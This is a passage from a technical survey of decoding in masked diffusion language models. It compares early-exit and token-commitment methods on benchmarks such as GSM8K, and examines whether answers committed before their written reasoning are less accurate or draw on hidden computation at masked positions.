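where φ_i runs from 0, with no visible token within eight positions, to 1, when all sixteen are visible. Each visible token counts half as much as one a position closer. On Dream, one visible neighbour lowers the requirement from 90 to about 68, and one on each side lowers it to about 45. With all sixteen visible it is 1, which practically any top token meets. The decoder then fills the gap however unsure the model is.

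*Just on Time* also derives a limit on how often later text would have changed a committed token. At a ratio of 90, the runner-up holds at most 1/91 of the two tokens' combined probability. If the model's probabilities are accurate, that share stays the same on average as more text appears, so the chance that it ever reaches one half is at most twice its present value, or about 2.2%.

The limit covers only swaps between the top two tokens, and it fails if the model is confidently wrong. In one GSM8K problem, a recipe made 32 ounces of sauce using half as many ounces of tomatoes. Full decoding correctly wrote "32/2", but JoT committed to multiplying by 2 and got 64 instead of 16. The rest of its calculation was consistent with the mistake.

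### Saving work on tokens already written

*Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* (Oba, Bollegala and colleagues, 2026) addresses another source of waste in standard decoders, which recompute every position on every pass, including those whose tokens are already committed. The paper's method, SureLock, locks a committed position once its predicted distribution has barely changed since the previous step. By default, the position must also be among the most confident fifth of the candidates.

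The network then skips the computation for that position, but keeps its stored attention vectors so that other positions can still use it as context. SureLock reduces the computation in later steps, but it still runs all the planned denoising steps, whereas the other methods produce an answer in fewer steps.

On LLaDA-8B, this cut the arithmetic by 30% to 50%, but cut the running time by less. In one test with 256 positions, 46% less arithmetic gave only 1.3 times the throughput, and single short responses were no faster.

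### What happens to the rationale

| Method | What it tests | Where | What happens to the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | Average logit gap | Answer region | Filled in at once |
| Entropy exit | Sum of entropies | Answer region | Left partly blank |
| ICE | Average top probability | Answer region | Left partly blank |
| SchED | Average logit gap | Whole response | Filled in at once |
| JoT | Ratio of top two probabilities | Each masked position | Finished in fewer steps |
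| SureLock | Change since the last step | Each committed position | Finished in all planned steps |

A blank rationale is fine when only the answer matters, as in a multiple-choice test, but it is useless to someone who wants to check the reasoning. Prophet and SchED return a full-length output, but the part they fill in at the exit may be garbled. With JoT and SureLock, the answer can still change in response to new reasoning while it is still masked.

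### Direct comparisons

Horvitz and colleagues ran Prophet with its published settings against their own exit. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | No exit | Prophet | Entropy exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.8% | 74.3% (1.56×) | 74.8% (1.55×) |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.3% | 72.2% (1.02×) | 76.2% (1.86×) |

On GSM8K, the two rules are effectively tied, and both lose at least 4 points at this speed. A stricter entropy limit of 0.1 kept accuracy at 78.0% with a 1.29× speedup.

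The entropy exit scored higher than Prophet on CommonsenseQA because stopping early happened to improve the answers on this benchmark. Prophet used 252 of the 256 steps on average, so its score is practically that of full decoding. The entropy exit's limit was also 1.2, compared with 0.2 in the GSM8K row, while Prophet's thresholds stayed the same. With looser thresholds, Prophet might have gained as much.

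*Just on Time* compares more methods and reports their speedups in steps. One method is KLASS, which fills a position when its prediction is confident and has stopped changing between steps.

| Method | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, HumanEval | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoding | 81.1% | 59.1% | 74.5% | 47.6% |
| Prophet | 68.6% (2.79×) | 56.7% (9.17×) | 64.4% (2.74×) | 40.9% (1.89×) |
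| KLASS | 82.7% (2.45×) | 59.8% (7.92×) | 74.2% (2.58×) | 40.2% (2.53×) |
| Fast-dLLM | 78.4% (4.08×) | 53.7% (7.32×) | 75.1% (3.40×) | 39.0% (3.05×) |
| JoT | 78.8% (5.54×) | 58.5% (19.60×) | 73.4% (3.75×) | 44.5% (2.12×) |

On GSM8K, all three token-level methods kept far more accuracy than Prophet, mostly at higher speeds. HumanEval is so small that gaps of a few points mean little. The 19.60-fold reduction in steps produced a 15.15-fold reduction in running time. The comparison favored JoT because its developers chose its thresholds on the benchmarks they report, while the other methods kept their recommended settings.

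Token-level methods can save more than an early exit because they speed up the whole rationale, while an exit only cuts off the end. In Horvitz and colleagues' results for LLaDA on GSM8K, Fast-dLLM's rule for filling confident positions in parallel gave a 3.3-fold speedup and 79.0% accuracy. Adding the entropy exit raised the speedup to 4.0-fold, with 78.9% accuracy. That gain of about a fifth is not much larger than the 12% that Prophet added to Fast-dLLM.

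Results from different papers cannot be ranked against each other. Prophet reduced LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.3 points in its developers' first tests, 4.5 points in tests by Horvitz and colleagues, and 10.1 points in *Just on Time*. All of these tests come from groups promoting their own methods.

### Long and open-ended answers

Like Prophet, the entropy exit and ICE need a marked answer region, which rules out essays and most conversation. Horvitz and colleagues tested only short answers. Their exit rule also sums entropy over the answer's tokens, so the total grows with the answer's length. A 200-token function would need an average entropy below 0.0005 per token to meet a limit of 0.1. A limit loose enough for long answers would let a few very uncertain tokens through.

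SchED can handle a summary because it averages the gap over the whole response, but one undecided token barely changes that average. If the gap at one of 512 positions drops from 7 to 0.5, the average falls by about 0.01, even if that position holds a name or a date. End-of-text tokens after a short response may also raise the average. That could explain SchED's lower translation scores on one version of LLaDA, where runs ended after roughly 10 of 256 steps. The score fell from 60.8 to 55.4 for English to French and from 54.3 to 47.9 for English to German.

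JoT avoids both problems because it needs no answer region and does not average, but there is little evidence on how it performs on open-ended text. In *Just on Time*, Dream continued 128 web texts by 256 tokens each, and its output resembled human writing slightly more with JoT than with full decoding. However, full decoding sampled its tokens while JoT always took the most probable one, so the test does not isolate the effect of stopping early. No test used more than 512 tokens, and translation and creative writing remain untested.

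Oba and colleagues tested open-ended text more directly. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades responses to varied requests on a ten-point scale, SureLock changed LLaDA's average score by between −0.2 and +0.4. It did more harm when the base model continued short Wikipedia passages. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. With one step per token, perplexity rose by 31% for 64-token continuations but by only 4% for 512-token ones. A much stricter locking threshold reduced the 31% increase to 14% and still saved about a third of the arithmetic.

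## Does fixing the answer early make it less accurate?

Fixing the answer early lowers accuracy when the decoder commits a token that the model would later have corrected. How often this happens depends on the model, the canvas and the kind of problem. In some tests, the timing made no measurable difference to accuracy.

### Wrong answers written first

Horvitz and colleagues show the failure in a GSM8K problem about a man buying 16 glasses. Each glass costs 5 dollars, but every second one costs only 60% of that, so the right total is 64 dollars. LLaDA filled a canvas of 128 positions in free order, without blocks. By step 10 it had committed "Solution: 48" at the end, with almost everything before it still blank. By step 20 it had added the sum 30 + 18 = 48 just above. It then had to fill in the remaining lines to match 30 and 18, and it used the wrong quantities, pricing eight glasses as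 6 × 5 and the other eight as 5 × 3.6.

Horvitz and colleagues say that decoding in free order often makes these models write a wrong answer and then justify it, but they don't count how often this happens. Their accuracy figures are consistent with the claim. On 500 GSM8K problems, LLaDA scored 53.4% in free order, with the answer appearing at step 17 on average, and 79.0% from left to right, with the answer at step 84. But the free-order responses were also much shorter, at 75 tokens instead of 115. Dream's free-order responses averaged only 24 tokens, and its score fell to 34.2%. Some of the lost accuracy must come from responses that ended before the model had done any reasoning.

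### Keeping commitments near the leftmost mask

To test the effect of order more directly, Yeom and colleagues restricted where the decoder may commit and left the model alone. They call the method frontier gating. The frontier f(t) is the leftmost position that is still masked at step t, and the decoder may fill position i only if

$$i < f(t) + w$$

with a width w of 16. The network still reads and scores the whole canvas. The prompt, the number of steps and the number of tokens per step stay the same. An answer 200 positions to the right has to wait until the text before it is nearly complete.

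On 1,069 GSM8K questions, frontier gating raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 74.3% to 83.2% with a step-by-step prompt. With a prompt that only specified the answer format, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 82.5%. The step-by-step instruction lowered the free-order decoder's accuracy by 2.6 points, while its effect on the gated decoder was too small to distinguish from zero. This result fits the earlier finding that the instruction makes answer-first runs more common.

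Gating helped most when the answer had come before the reasoning. Among the questions that free order got wrong with the format-only prompt, gating corrected 59.5% of the answer-first runs and 16.4% of the others. Part of this difference is expected, because gating probably changes a run less when the reasoning already came first. The questions in the two groups may also differ in other ways, since Yeom and colleagues did not assign runs to the groups.

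When LLaDA was prompted for only the answer, gating changed nothing because the whole response fitted inside the window. LLaDA scored 45.7% this way on the first 247 questions, compared with 84.6% on the same questions with written reasoning and the gate.

### Room for the reasoning

On MATH-500, the benefit of frontier gating for LLaDA-8B almost disappears as the canvas grows. The table shows the change in accuracy from gating, in percentage points.

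| Canvas length | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | +9.3 | +13.0 | +3.2 |
| 512 | +8.1 | +6.9 | +2.4 |
| 768 | +1.2 | not tested | not tested |
| 1,024 | +0.4 | +4.9 | +5.3 |

For LLaDA-8B, the gain shrinks with the backfill (the share of the rationale written after the answer). With 256 positions, the free-order decoder had used only 19% of the canvas for reasoning when it committed the answer, compared with 96% for the gated decoder. An early answer therefore wastes space, because text written afterwards can't change it. Gating raised the score about as much as doubling the canvas did. LLaDA-8B scored 35.6% with gating and 512 positions, and 34.8% without gating and 1,024 positions.

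Wasted space can't explain the gains in the other two columns. LLaDA-1.5 gained 4.9 points on the longest canvas, where its backfill was only 6%, and Dream gained at every length although it hardly ever writes reasoning after the answer. Dream's largest gain depends on 54 free-order responses that filled the whole canvas and were all wrong. Without them, that gain falls to 1.0 point, which could be chance.

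### Answers cut short

Early end-of-text tokens can also lower accuracy by leaving too little room for the response. Yeom and colleagues suppressed these tokens in their main tests. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026) allowed them and measured how much of the accuracy loss they cause. Its decoder fills every position whose top token has a probability of at least 0.9. If there is none, it fills only the position whose top token has the highest probability.

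The table gives GSM8K accuracy for LLaDA-8B with two different prompts. It also gives accuracy for Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion (NLD) 3B and Fast-dLLM v2 7B, which were both trained to write in blocks of 32. Except in the last row, LLaDA had an undivided canvas of 256 positions and the other two models used blocks of 128.

| Decoder | LLaDA, prompt A | LLaDA, prompt B | NLD-3B | Fast-dLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
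| Free order | 50.6% | 35.5% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| End-of-text tokens only at the frontier | 54.0% | 57.4% | 86.2% | 79.5% |
| Frontier gating | 72.6% | 80.7% | 87.3% | 80.8% |
| All tokens only at the frontier | 71.6% | 82.3% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Free order in the usual small blocks | 73.2% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 84.8% |

For NLD-3B, restricting the end-of-text token recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, so the order of the other tokens hardly matters on this benchmark. The same restriction recovers none of the lost accuracy for Fast-dLLM v2. LLaDA loses accuracy from both the end-of-text token and the order of the other tokens, in proportions that depend on the prompt.

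Committing several tokens per step did not lower accuracy. With prompt A, LLaDA scored 50.6% this way and 49.9% when it committed one token per step in order of confidence.

The last row shows that frontier gating mostly recovers accuracy that small blocks would have kept. Yeom and colleagues found similar results on their first 247 GSM8K questions with the format-only prompt, where LLaDA scored 84.6% with the gate and 84.2% with blocks of 32. These results give little reason to expect a large gain from adding the gate to a decoder that already uses small blocks.

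### Withholding only the answer

Frontier gating changes the order of hundreds of tokens, so it can't show whether the answer token in particular matters. Yeom and colleagues tested this on their 640 four-option questions, in which a single reserved slot holds the answer letter. They ran each question three ways:

- **Free.** The decoder could fill any position at any time.
- **Answer delay.** The decoder could not fill the answer slot until step 140 of 281.
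- **Matched rationale delay.** The decoder could not fill one particular rationale position until step 140. This was the position that had committed closest in time to the answer in the free run, usually within one step of it.

| Model | Free | Rationale delay | Answer delay | Answer delay minus rationale delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | +2.2 |
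| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | +13.9 |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the LLaDA results depend on few questions. LLaDA-8B answered 25 questions correctly only with the answer delay and 9 only with the rationale delay.

Delaying the answer improved accuracy more than the matched control, which delayed the rationale instead, so the benefit depends on which early tokens are held back. On LLaDA-8B, the answer delay displaced a median of 81.5 of the decoder's choices, compared with 115 for the rationale delay, so greater disruption to decoding doesn't explain its advantage.

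The control doesn't show why the answer position is special. Yeom and colleagues point out that the answer may simply be an unusually influential token, and that a stricter test would delay other influential positions, such as a key intermediate result. The scoring also favours delaying the answer. By step 140 half the canvas is filled in, so the model should be better at predicting any token delayed until then. A better prediction of the answer letter counts directly towards the score, but a better word in the rationale counts only if it changes the letter. The test therefore can't distinguish harm to the reasoning from a simpler effect, in which the model predicts a delayed answer better because it has more of its own text to base it on.

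Dream had far more errors to correct than the LLaDA models did, so its larger gain does not mean that it commits too early more often. Delaying the answer removed about a quarter of each LLaDA model's errors in the free runs and a third of Dream's. Dream's low starting score is unexplained, and invalid answers cannot account for it because Dream always gave a valid letter.

### Delaying the end of an ordinary response

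The reserved slot makes models commit the answer within the first few steps, much sooner than in ordinary responses. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *HiLo-RD*, ran a similar test without a slot. They took 155 problems that LLaDA-8B got wrong with 512 positions and right with 1,024. They went back to the point in each 512-position run just before the decoder first committed text near the end of the response, then blocked the positions at the end for the first 10% of the remaining steps.

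This produced the right answer on 67 of the problems, or 43.2%. A control that instead blocked whichever position currently scored highest produced the right answer on 47, or 30.3%. A general disturbance therefore also helped, but less than delaying the end of the response. Because the set contained only problems the model had failed, the experiment can't show how many correct answers the same delay would have made wrong.

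Li, Yu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that control how much each position draws on the others. After the decoder committed text at the end, attention from the unfinished positions near the start shifted towards that text and away from the finished reasoning. The shift was small. After 32 more steps, attention to the end text had risen by about 4 percentage points and attention to the reasoning had fallen by about 2.

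They then trained the model so that its internal states on the smaller canvas matched those on the larger one. GSM8K accuracy with 512 positions rose from 68.8% to 78.2%, and the average response shrank from 363 to 271 tokens. The training changes the model's predictions as well as their order, so the gain can't be credited only to fixing the answer later.

### The Flexibility Trap

A decoder can also put off hard decisions inside the reasoning. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that low-confidence remasking tends to skip words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since" and fill them in later. These words often mark points where a solution could go several ways, and a left-to-right decoder has to choose a direction when it reaches them. If the text after such a word is already there, the word only has to connect two fixed pieces, and its entropy is much lower when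 the decoder fills it in.

Ni and colleagues compared free-order and left-to-right decoding using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. With a single sample, free order inside blocks of 32 tokens was competitive with left-to-right decoding and often better. As k grew, left-to-right decoding did better than free order. With 1,024 samples per problem on HumanEval, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only when decoding left to right and 0.6% only in free order. Free order reduced the variety of the solutions, which matters for reinforcement learning because a model can learn only from correct solutions that it sometimes produces.

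Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, trace most of this loss to a different cause. When the temperature is above zero, low-confidence remasking draws a random token at every masked position and then keeps only the draw with the highest probability. An unlikely token survives only if no other position has drawn a likelier one. In a simplified model with m identical masked positions, each of which draws something other than its top token with probability q, the chance of committing such a token is

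$$q^m$$

Even with q = 0.9, this is about 0.00014% for 128 positions. Jeon and colleagues saw the same effect in LLaDA, where only 0.7% of the committed tokens differed from the model's top-ranked token on GSM8K at a temperature of 1.2.

They then had the decoder pick the most confident position first and sample a token only at that position. The share rose to 37.6%, and pass@k became comparable to that of left-to-right decoding, even though this decoder also postpones uncertain positions. In *Fork-dLLM*, Frković, Jazbec and Naesseth (2026) likewise found that confidence-based decoders have coverage close to that of left-to-right decoding when their temperature and threshold are well tuned.

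So postponing the connecting words is probably not the main reason for the lost variety. The dispute doesn't affect Yeom and colleagues' results, because they used a temperature of zero, where the two ways of drawing tokens are identical.

### Waiting for nearby text

When a decoder works in blocks, it fills the last uncertain positions in each block without access to any of the text that follows. *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the blocks with a window that starts at the leftmost mask and holds at most 16 masked positions. Inside the window, the decoder fills every position where its confidence is at least 0.9, or the most confident one if none qualifies. Uncertain positions can stay masked while the window extends to the right, up to 128 positions in total.

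In one programming problem, Dream had to write a function that collects the elements of some lists without repeats. The code needed to check whether an element was already in "res", the variable holding the results. When Dream decoded in blocks, the variable name fell at a block boundary, and Dream filled in "tup", the list the code was reading from. With the sliding window, Dream left the name blank until "res.append" appeared nearby, then filled it in correctly.

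Across five models and five benchmarks, scores were on average 1.73 points higher than with blocks, in about the same time. LLaDA's score rose from 78.3% to 79.1% on GSM8K and from 43.3% to 43.9% on HumanEval. Some scores fell, including Dream's on MATH-500, which dropped from 44.8% to 43.8%.

Shu and colleagues say their method beats Prophet because Prophet decodes early, but the comparison is weak evidence for that. On GSM8K, LLaDA scores 79.1% with their method and 77.9% with Prophet. The Prophet figure equals the published one, so it may come from a different setup. Their method also delays uncertain tokens of every kind and was not designed to hold back the final answer.

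### Where a later answer does not help

Yeom and colleagues found that frontier gating did not help on code. It changed LLaDA's score by −1.2 points on HumanEval and −0.4 on MBPP, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. A function has no short answer that the decoder could fix separately from the work leading to it. Makarov and colleagues found that committing only at the frontier helped in most of their code tests, but their decoder could also cut a program short with an early end-of-text token.

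Later answers were not steadily more accurate either. Yeom and colleagues tested gate widths of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 on MATH-500 with LLaDA-8B. All five were more accurate than free order, but their accuracies differed only within the margin of error, even though the answer's timing changed. Perhaps the answer only needs to wait for the steps it depends on.

Free order is clearly better on some problems. Horvitz and colleagues tested LLaDA and Dream on small Sudoku puzzles, where the easiest cell to fill could be anywhere. LLaDA scored 47.6% in free order and 36.1% from left to right, while Dream scored 61.3% in free order and 17.3% from left to right.

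Yu and colleagues also found that LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy hardly changed when the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. The entropy exit leaves much of the rationale unwritten, yet it lowered LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy by less than a point and raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA. If an early answer were harmful in itself, the exit should have lowered accuracy much more.

### A settled prediction is not a commitment

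The results fit together once one separates the model's prediction from the decoder's decision to make it permanent. A prediction is settled if it would stay the same however much more text the decoder wrote. Committing it then costs nothing. If the prediction would still have changed, committing it blocks that change, for better or worse. The accuracy gained by waiting is

$$\Delta = P(\text{early wrong, later right}) - P(\text{early right, later wrong})$$

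The answer-delay test measures how often waiting corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. For LLaDA-8B, waiting until step 140 left the letter unchanged on 92.8% of the questions. It corrected a wrong letter on 4.5% and replaced a right letter with a wrong one on 1.2%, for a net gain of 3.3 points over the free run. For Dream, waiting corrected 18.0% and spoiled 3.6%. Committing early did little damage to LLaDA's accuracy because most of its letters were settled within the first few steps, whereas far more of Dream's were still unsettled. An early exit can also raise accuracy, since correct answers sometimes disappear later in a run.

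The entropy exit fixes an answer only when the model is nearly certain of it. With an entropy limit of 0.1, a one-token answer with only one alternative needs a probability of about 98%. Low-confidence remasking has no minimum probability, so the decoder will commit an answer at 40% if that is the highest probability of any candidate in the sequence.

When no LLaDA token reached 0.9 confidence, the decoder had to commit to the best one available. Makarov and colleagues found that these forced choices caused most of the failures that left-to-right decoding avoided. They compared each failed run with a left-to-right run that solved the same problem, and looked for the first commitment that differed. Forced choices made up 17% of LLaDA's commitments but were the first difference in 68% of these failures.

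Frković and colleagues' decoder changes only what happens when no token reaches the threshold. It then fills the leftmost mask. When Makarov and colleagues applied that rule to LLaDA, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 50.6% to 67.9% with one prompt and from 35.5% to 75.4% with the other. They also replayed failed runs of NLD-3B and Fast-dLLM v2 with a single step changed. Changing the step where the run first departed from left-to-right order fixed more of the failures than changing a similar earlier step, by 7 to 39 percentage points.

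A prediction made with high confidence can still change. In the three models trained on blocks, tokens committed ahead of the frontier were about 8 to 15 times as likely as tokens committed at the frontier with equal confidence to start a run that ended differently, for better or worse. In LLaDA the ratio was 1.3 to 1.9. These ratios are somewhat inflated because the comparison runs always committed at the frontier. But an early exit also relies on a prediction far ahead of the finished text, so a confidence threshold that is safe for LLaDA may be too low for a model trained on blocks.

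## What computation produces an answer before its reasoning is written?

When most of the rationale is still masked, the network could produce the answer in four ways. It could compute the answer from the question in a single pass, or over repeated passes as more tokens are filled in. It could rely on the few rationale tokens already committed. Or it could use internal calculations at the masked positions, even though those calculations never appear as text.

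With the standard sampler, earlier passes can affect an early answer only through the tokens they committed, so repeated passes are not a separate source of computation. This qualifies a warning from Yeom and colleagues, who say an early answer should not be treated as a guess from a prior, because several full passes may have come before it.

### How much one pass can do

In the reserved-slot test by Yeom and colleagues, LLaDA-8B typically chose the answer letter with only about five other generated tokens visible, yet it got 86.7% right. Always choosing the most common letter would have scored 26.7%. So a single pass over the question, with almost no written reasoning, can often find the right option. The test is fairly easy, though, because the wrong options were answers to other questions, matched only for order of magnitude, and the model may have rejected some of them without a full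 calculation. A single pass does worse when there are no options to choose from. The first-pass drafts that Wang and colleagues extracted were rarely right on MATH-500.

A pass has a fixed number of layers, 32 in LLaDA-8B, which limits how many dependent operations it can chain together. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) derives this limit for an idealised model. If the number of denoising steps stays constant as the input grows, the model can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth and polynomial size. Checking whether a string of bits has an even number of ones is outside that class, but the model can do it if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length.

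Another of their results concerns a model that predicts every masked token perfectly from every partial canvas. Such a model would predict the final answer perfectly from the question alone, so it can exist only for problems that a single pass can solve. On harder problems, some early answers are bound to be wrong, and the decoder has to write intermediate results first. These results apply as inputs grow without limit, so they can't show whether 32 layers are enough to solve a GSM8K problem with three or four operations in one pass.

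### Reading positions that are still masked

A single pass can use more than the question and the visible tokens. In each layer, attention updates the hidden state of the answer position a with a weighted sum over all positions j. Leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward part, the update is

$$h_a^{(\ell+1)} = h_a^{(\ell)} + \sum_j \alpha_{aj}^{(\ell)}\, W^{(\ell)} h_j^{(\ell)}$$

The sum includes the masked positions. Before the first layer, they differ only in where they are. After it, each contains some information from the question, which the answer position can use from the second layer on. In the pens example, one possible but unobserved route is that the position that will later hold the product "12" represents 12 in the middle layers. The answer position could then subtract 2 from that value before any token is unmasked.

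In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried tested whether it matters that a masked position can read other masked positions. They use "latent tokens" for the masked positions that the network predicts but does not fill in at a given step, and which the position being filled can read. They trained a standard masked diffusion model and a modified one in which each masked position could attend only to visible tokens and itself. The table gives accuracy on Sudoku, Zebra logic puzzles and Countdown.

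| Task | Random order: standard / modified | Confidence order: standard / modified |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 12.1% / 4.1% | 80.2% / 68.1% |
| Zebra | 26.6% / 14.3% | 96.9% / 71.5% |
| Countdown | 17.9% / 9.4% | 27.3% / 18.4% |

Without latent tokens, accuracy fell on every task in both orders. The modified model took less compute to run because it skipped unneeded masked positions and processed about half as many tokens.

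The two models were trained separately, so they may differ in other ways too. He, Welleck and Fried therefore trained a third kind, in which the masked positions form a queue and each attends only to those ahead of it. They could then vary the number of latent tokens without retraining by moving n other masked positions ahead of the one to be filled. When positions are filled in order of confidence, n is a minimum, because the decoder chooses among eight candidates that can also attend to one another. Accuracy rose with n in most settings. On ordinary web text, the perplexity of an existing model with a similar design improved from about 48 to about 40.

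The one exception was a model trained on Sudoku puzzles, which improved little with more latent tokens, while a model trained to generate complete boards clearly improved on the same puzzles. He, Welleck and Fried suspect the training data caused the difference but leave the question open.

Whether extra positions help depends on how they are trained, not just on the room they give the network. In a further test on 36 × 36 Sudoku boards, a left-to-right model could read some of the blank positions ahead of it. Adding more of these positions led to fewer rule violations when training taught them to predict their own tokens, but made the boards worse when training scored only the next token. LLaDA's training scores every masked position, so its blanks do learn to predict their own tokens.

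The evidence for LLaDA is still indirect, because the models in the table have 6 to 22 million parameters and a Sudoku grid has no separate rationale and answer. The experiments show that blank positions can help a model predict other positions, but not that LLaDA's answer position uses a calculation done at blank rationale positions.

Extra masks can also reduce accuracy. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, gave models 50 worked examples, only 10 of them relevant, and asked for a one-token answer, such as which of three words is an adjective. They then added masks after the answer position and read the answer from a single pass. LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily as the number of masks grew. Dream was more robust but still lost 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks. This is consistent with the latent-token results, because these tasks need no intermediate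 result that a blank position could store.

### How a prediction forms across layers

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, examined the hidden states of LLaDA-8B as it solved ten GSM8K problems. They applied the network's output layer to the hidden states after each of the 32 layers, which gives the tokens the network would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer. Early layers predicted almost nothing useful, but the predictions from later layers were much closer to the final text, even at positions that were still masked.

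When Zhong, Fang and colleagues removed layers, accuracy fell from 70% with the full network to an average of 60.9% without one layer, 48.8% without two consecutive layers and 28.8% without four. Removing the first four layers left no correct answers. Each of the ten problems counts for 10 percentage points, so only the overall trend means much. It suggests that the prediction builds up over many layers, as it would have to if the answer position used results from other positions. But they compared the predictions with the model's final text, right or wrong, and did not track the answer separately.

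In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) changed the amount of computation in each pass by running some layers several times. In one test, the model had to fill in Sudoku cells in a fixed left-to-right order, so it could not start with the easy ones. A one-layer model solved 10.9% of the puzzles. With a single layer, a cell reads the other blanks before they have computed anything. In one example in the paper, 24 cells were wrong after running the layer once, 7 after running it twice, and none after running it three times.

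In a model of ordinary text, masked positions attended more to one another when a layer was repeated more times. The repeats helped most midway through decoding, when some context was in place but many positions were still masked. If LLaDA behaves similarly, hidden computation at masked positions may contribute more once part of the rationale is visible than on the first pass. However, repeating a layer also makes the network deeper, so the gains can't be attributed solely to attention between masked positions.

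### What the next pass has to rebuild

The standard sampler discards this hidden computation at the end of each pass. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) calls the loss the "sampling wall". Even a committed token keeps only part of what the network computed, because the next pass receives the same input whether the token was chosen with a probability of 51% or 80%.

In practice, the next pass rebuilds most of what was lost. Zhong, Fang and colleagues found that the final hidden states of consecutive steps had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The canvas had gained only about two tokens between steps, so the network was repeating nearly the same calculation. But the network can't continue from where the last pass ended, so a calculation that needs 50 layers won't fit into two 32-layer passes unless the decoder writes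 down an intermediate result.

Some of the discarded information would have been useful. Zhong, Fang and colleagues added a connection to LLaDA-8B that passes its final hidden states to the next step. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.5% on GSM8K with 256 positions, and from 23.4% to 38.3% on Countdown with 128 positions. Part of this gain probably comes from the accompanying fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning examples. When they trained only the new connection, accuracy still rose to 80.1% on GSM8K but fell slightly to 23.1% on Countdown. Jo, Yoon and colleagues trained models with a similar pathway and raised accuracy on a version of Countdown from 45% to 56.3%.

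In a related theoretical result, Svete and Sabharwal find that a masked diffusion model can match one that keeps its hidden states between passes. Because the masked diffusion model must use the written text as its memory, it may need more output positions, by a factor equal to the network's width.

### Answers without a rationale

If written text is the only memory between passes, LLaDA should do much worse when it can't write any reasoning. Yeom and colleagues asked LLaDA-8B the same 247 GSM8K questions with two prompts, both in free order. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other was the format-only prompt, which nearly always produced written reasoning. Accuracy was 45.7% with the answer-only prompt and 77.7% with the format-only prompt.

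Room to write out reasoning therefore matters a great deal, but LLaDA answered nearly half the questions without writing any. It may have calculated those answers within a forward pass or recalled some from training, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

The 32-point gap doesn't show that the readable text made the difference, because little of the computation could help the short answers. Both prompts used a canvas of 512 positions and 512 steps, so total computation was similar. But frontier gating, which keeps commitments near the first blank, changed nothing in these runs, so the decoder must have committed the short response within about the first 22 steps. Nearly all the remaining passes only wrote padding. In a GSM8K run with reasoning, by contrast, the decoder typically committed the answer at about step 238.

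The prompts also change what the blank positions are likely to hold. The hidden states there may represent intermediate quantities if the model is predicting a full solution, but almost all of the positions will become end-of-text tokens if it is predicting only the answer. So allowing reasoning simultaneously adds readable text, useful blank positions and more passes before the answer.

In the duck-egg problem from Horvitz and colleagues, LLaDA got the right answer only when its canvas was laid out for reasoning, but it had written just "To determine" when it reached that answer. Those two words contain no arithmetic, so the blank positions may have helped, though a single example can't rule out that the words or the changed layout had an effect.

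### Separating text from positions and passes

Researchers have tried to separate these factors in left-to-right models by replacing the reasoning with filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) compares answers given after a written chain of thought, after meaningless tokens such as dots, and immediately. On some specially designed tasks, transformers trained to use the dots reached perfect accuracy, while immediate answers were mostly wrong. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler improves the answers of more recent models, even when every question gets the same filler sequence.

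A version for LLaDA could use one prompt, one canvas length and a reserved answer slot at the end, and change only what stands before the slot:

| Positions before the answer | What the answer can use |
|---|---|
| End-of-text tokens | The question |
| Masks | The question and hidden activity at blank positions |
| The same irrelevant text for every question | The question and hidden activity at filled positions |
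| The model's own finished rationale | All of its written reasoning |

In each case, the experimenter would read the answer from one final pass. If masks scored well above end-of-text tokens, the blank positions would themselves be contributing to the answer. If the finished rationale scored well above both masks and filler, its content would matter, not only the space it occupies.

Testing the effect of the number of passes requires a different model, because repeating a pass over a fixed canvas changes nothing in the standard sampler. The model that Zhong, Fang and colleagues built could run 1, 10 or 100 passes over a canvas of masks without committing any token, so any gain in accuracy would come from hidden states alone.

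Neither Yeom and colleagues nor He, Welleck and Fried ran these comparisons. The results would also need careful interpretation, because a model that has never seen filler in place of a rationale might do badly just because the input is unfamiliar. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* shows that the benefit of filler depends on the model and on which tokens are used, and warns that inserting tokens also shifts positions and attention. A fair test would therefore need several kinds of filler.

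## Did the visible reasoning cause the answer?

Text that the decoder committed after the answer cannot have caused it. Earlier text may have, but the order alone does not prove that it did. Testing this requires changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes too. Such experiments on LLaDA and similar models show that a rationale can strongly steer an answer, but not that the rationale produced the answer in the first place.

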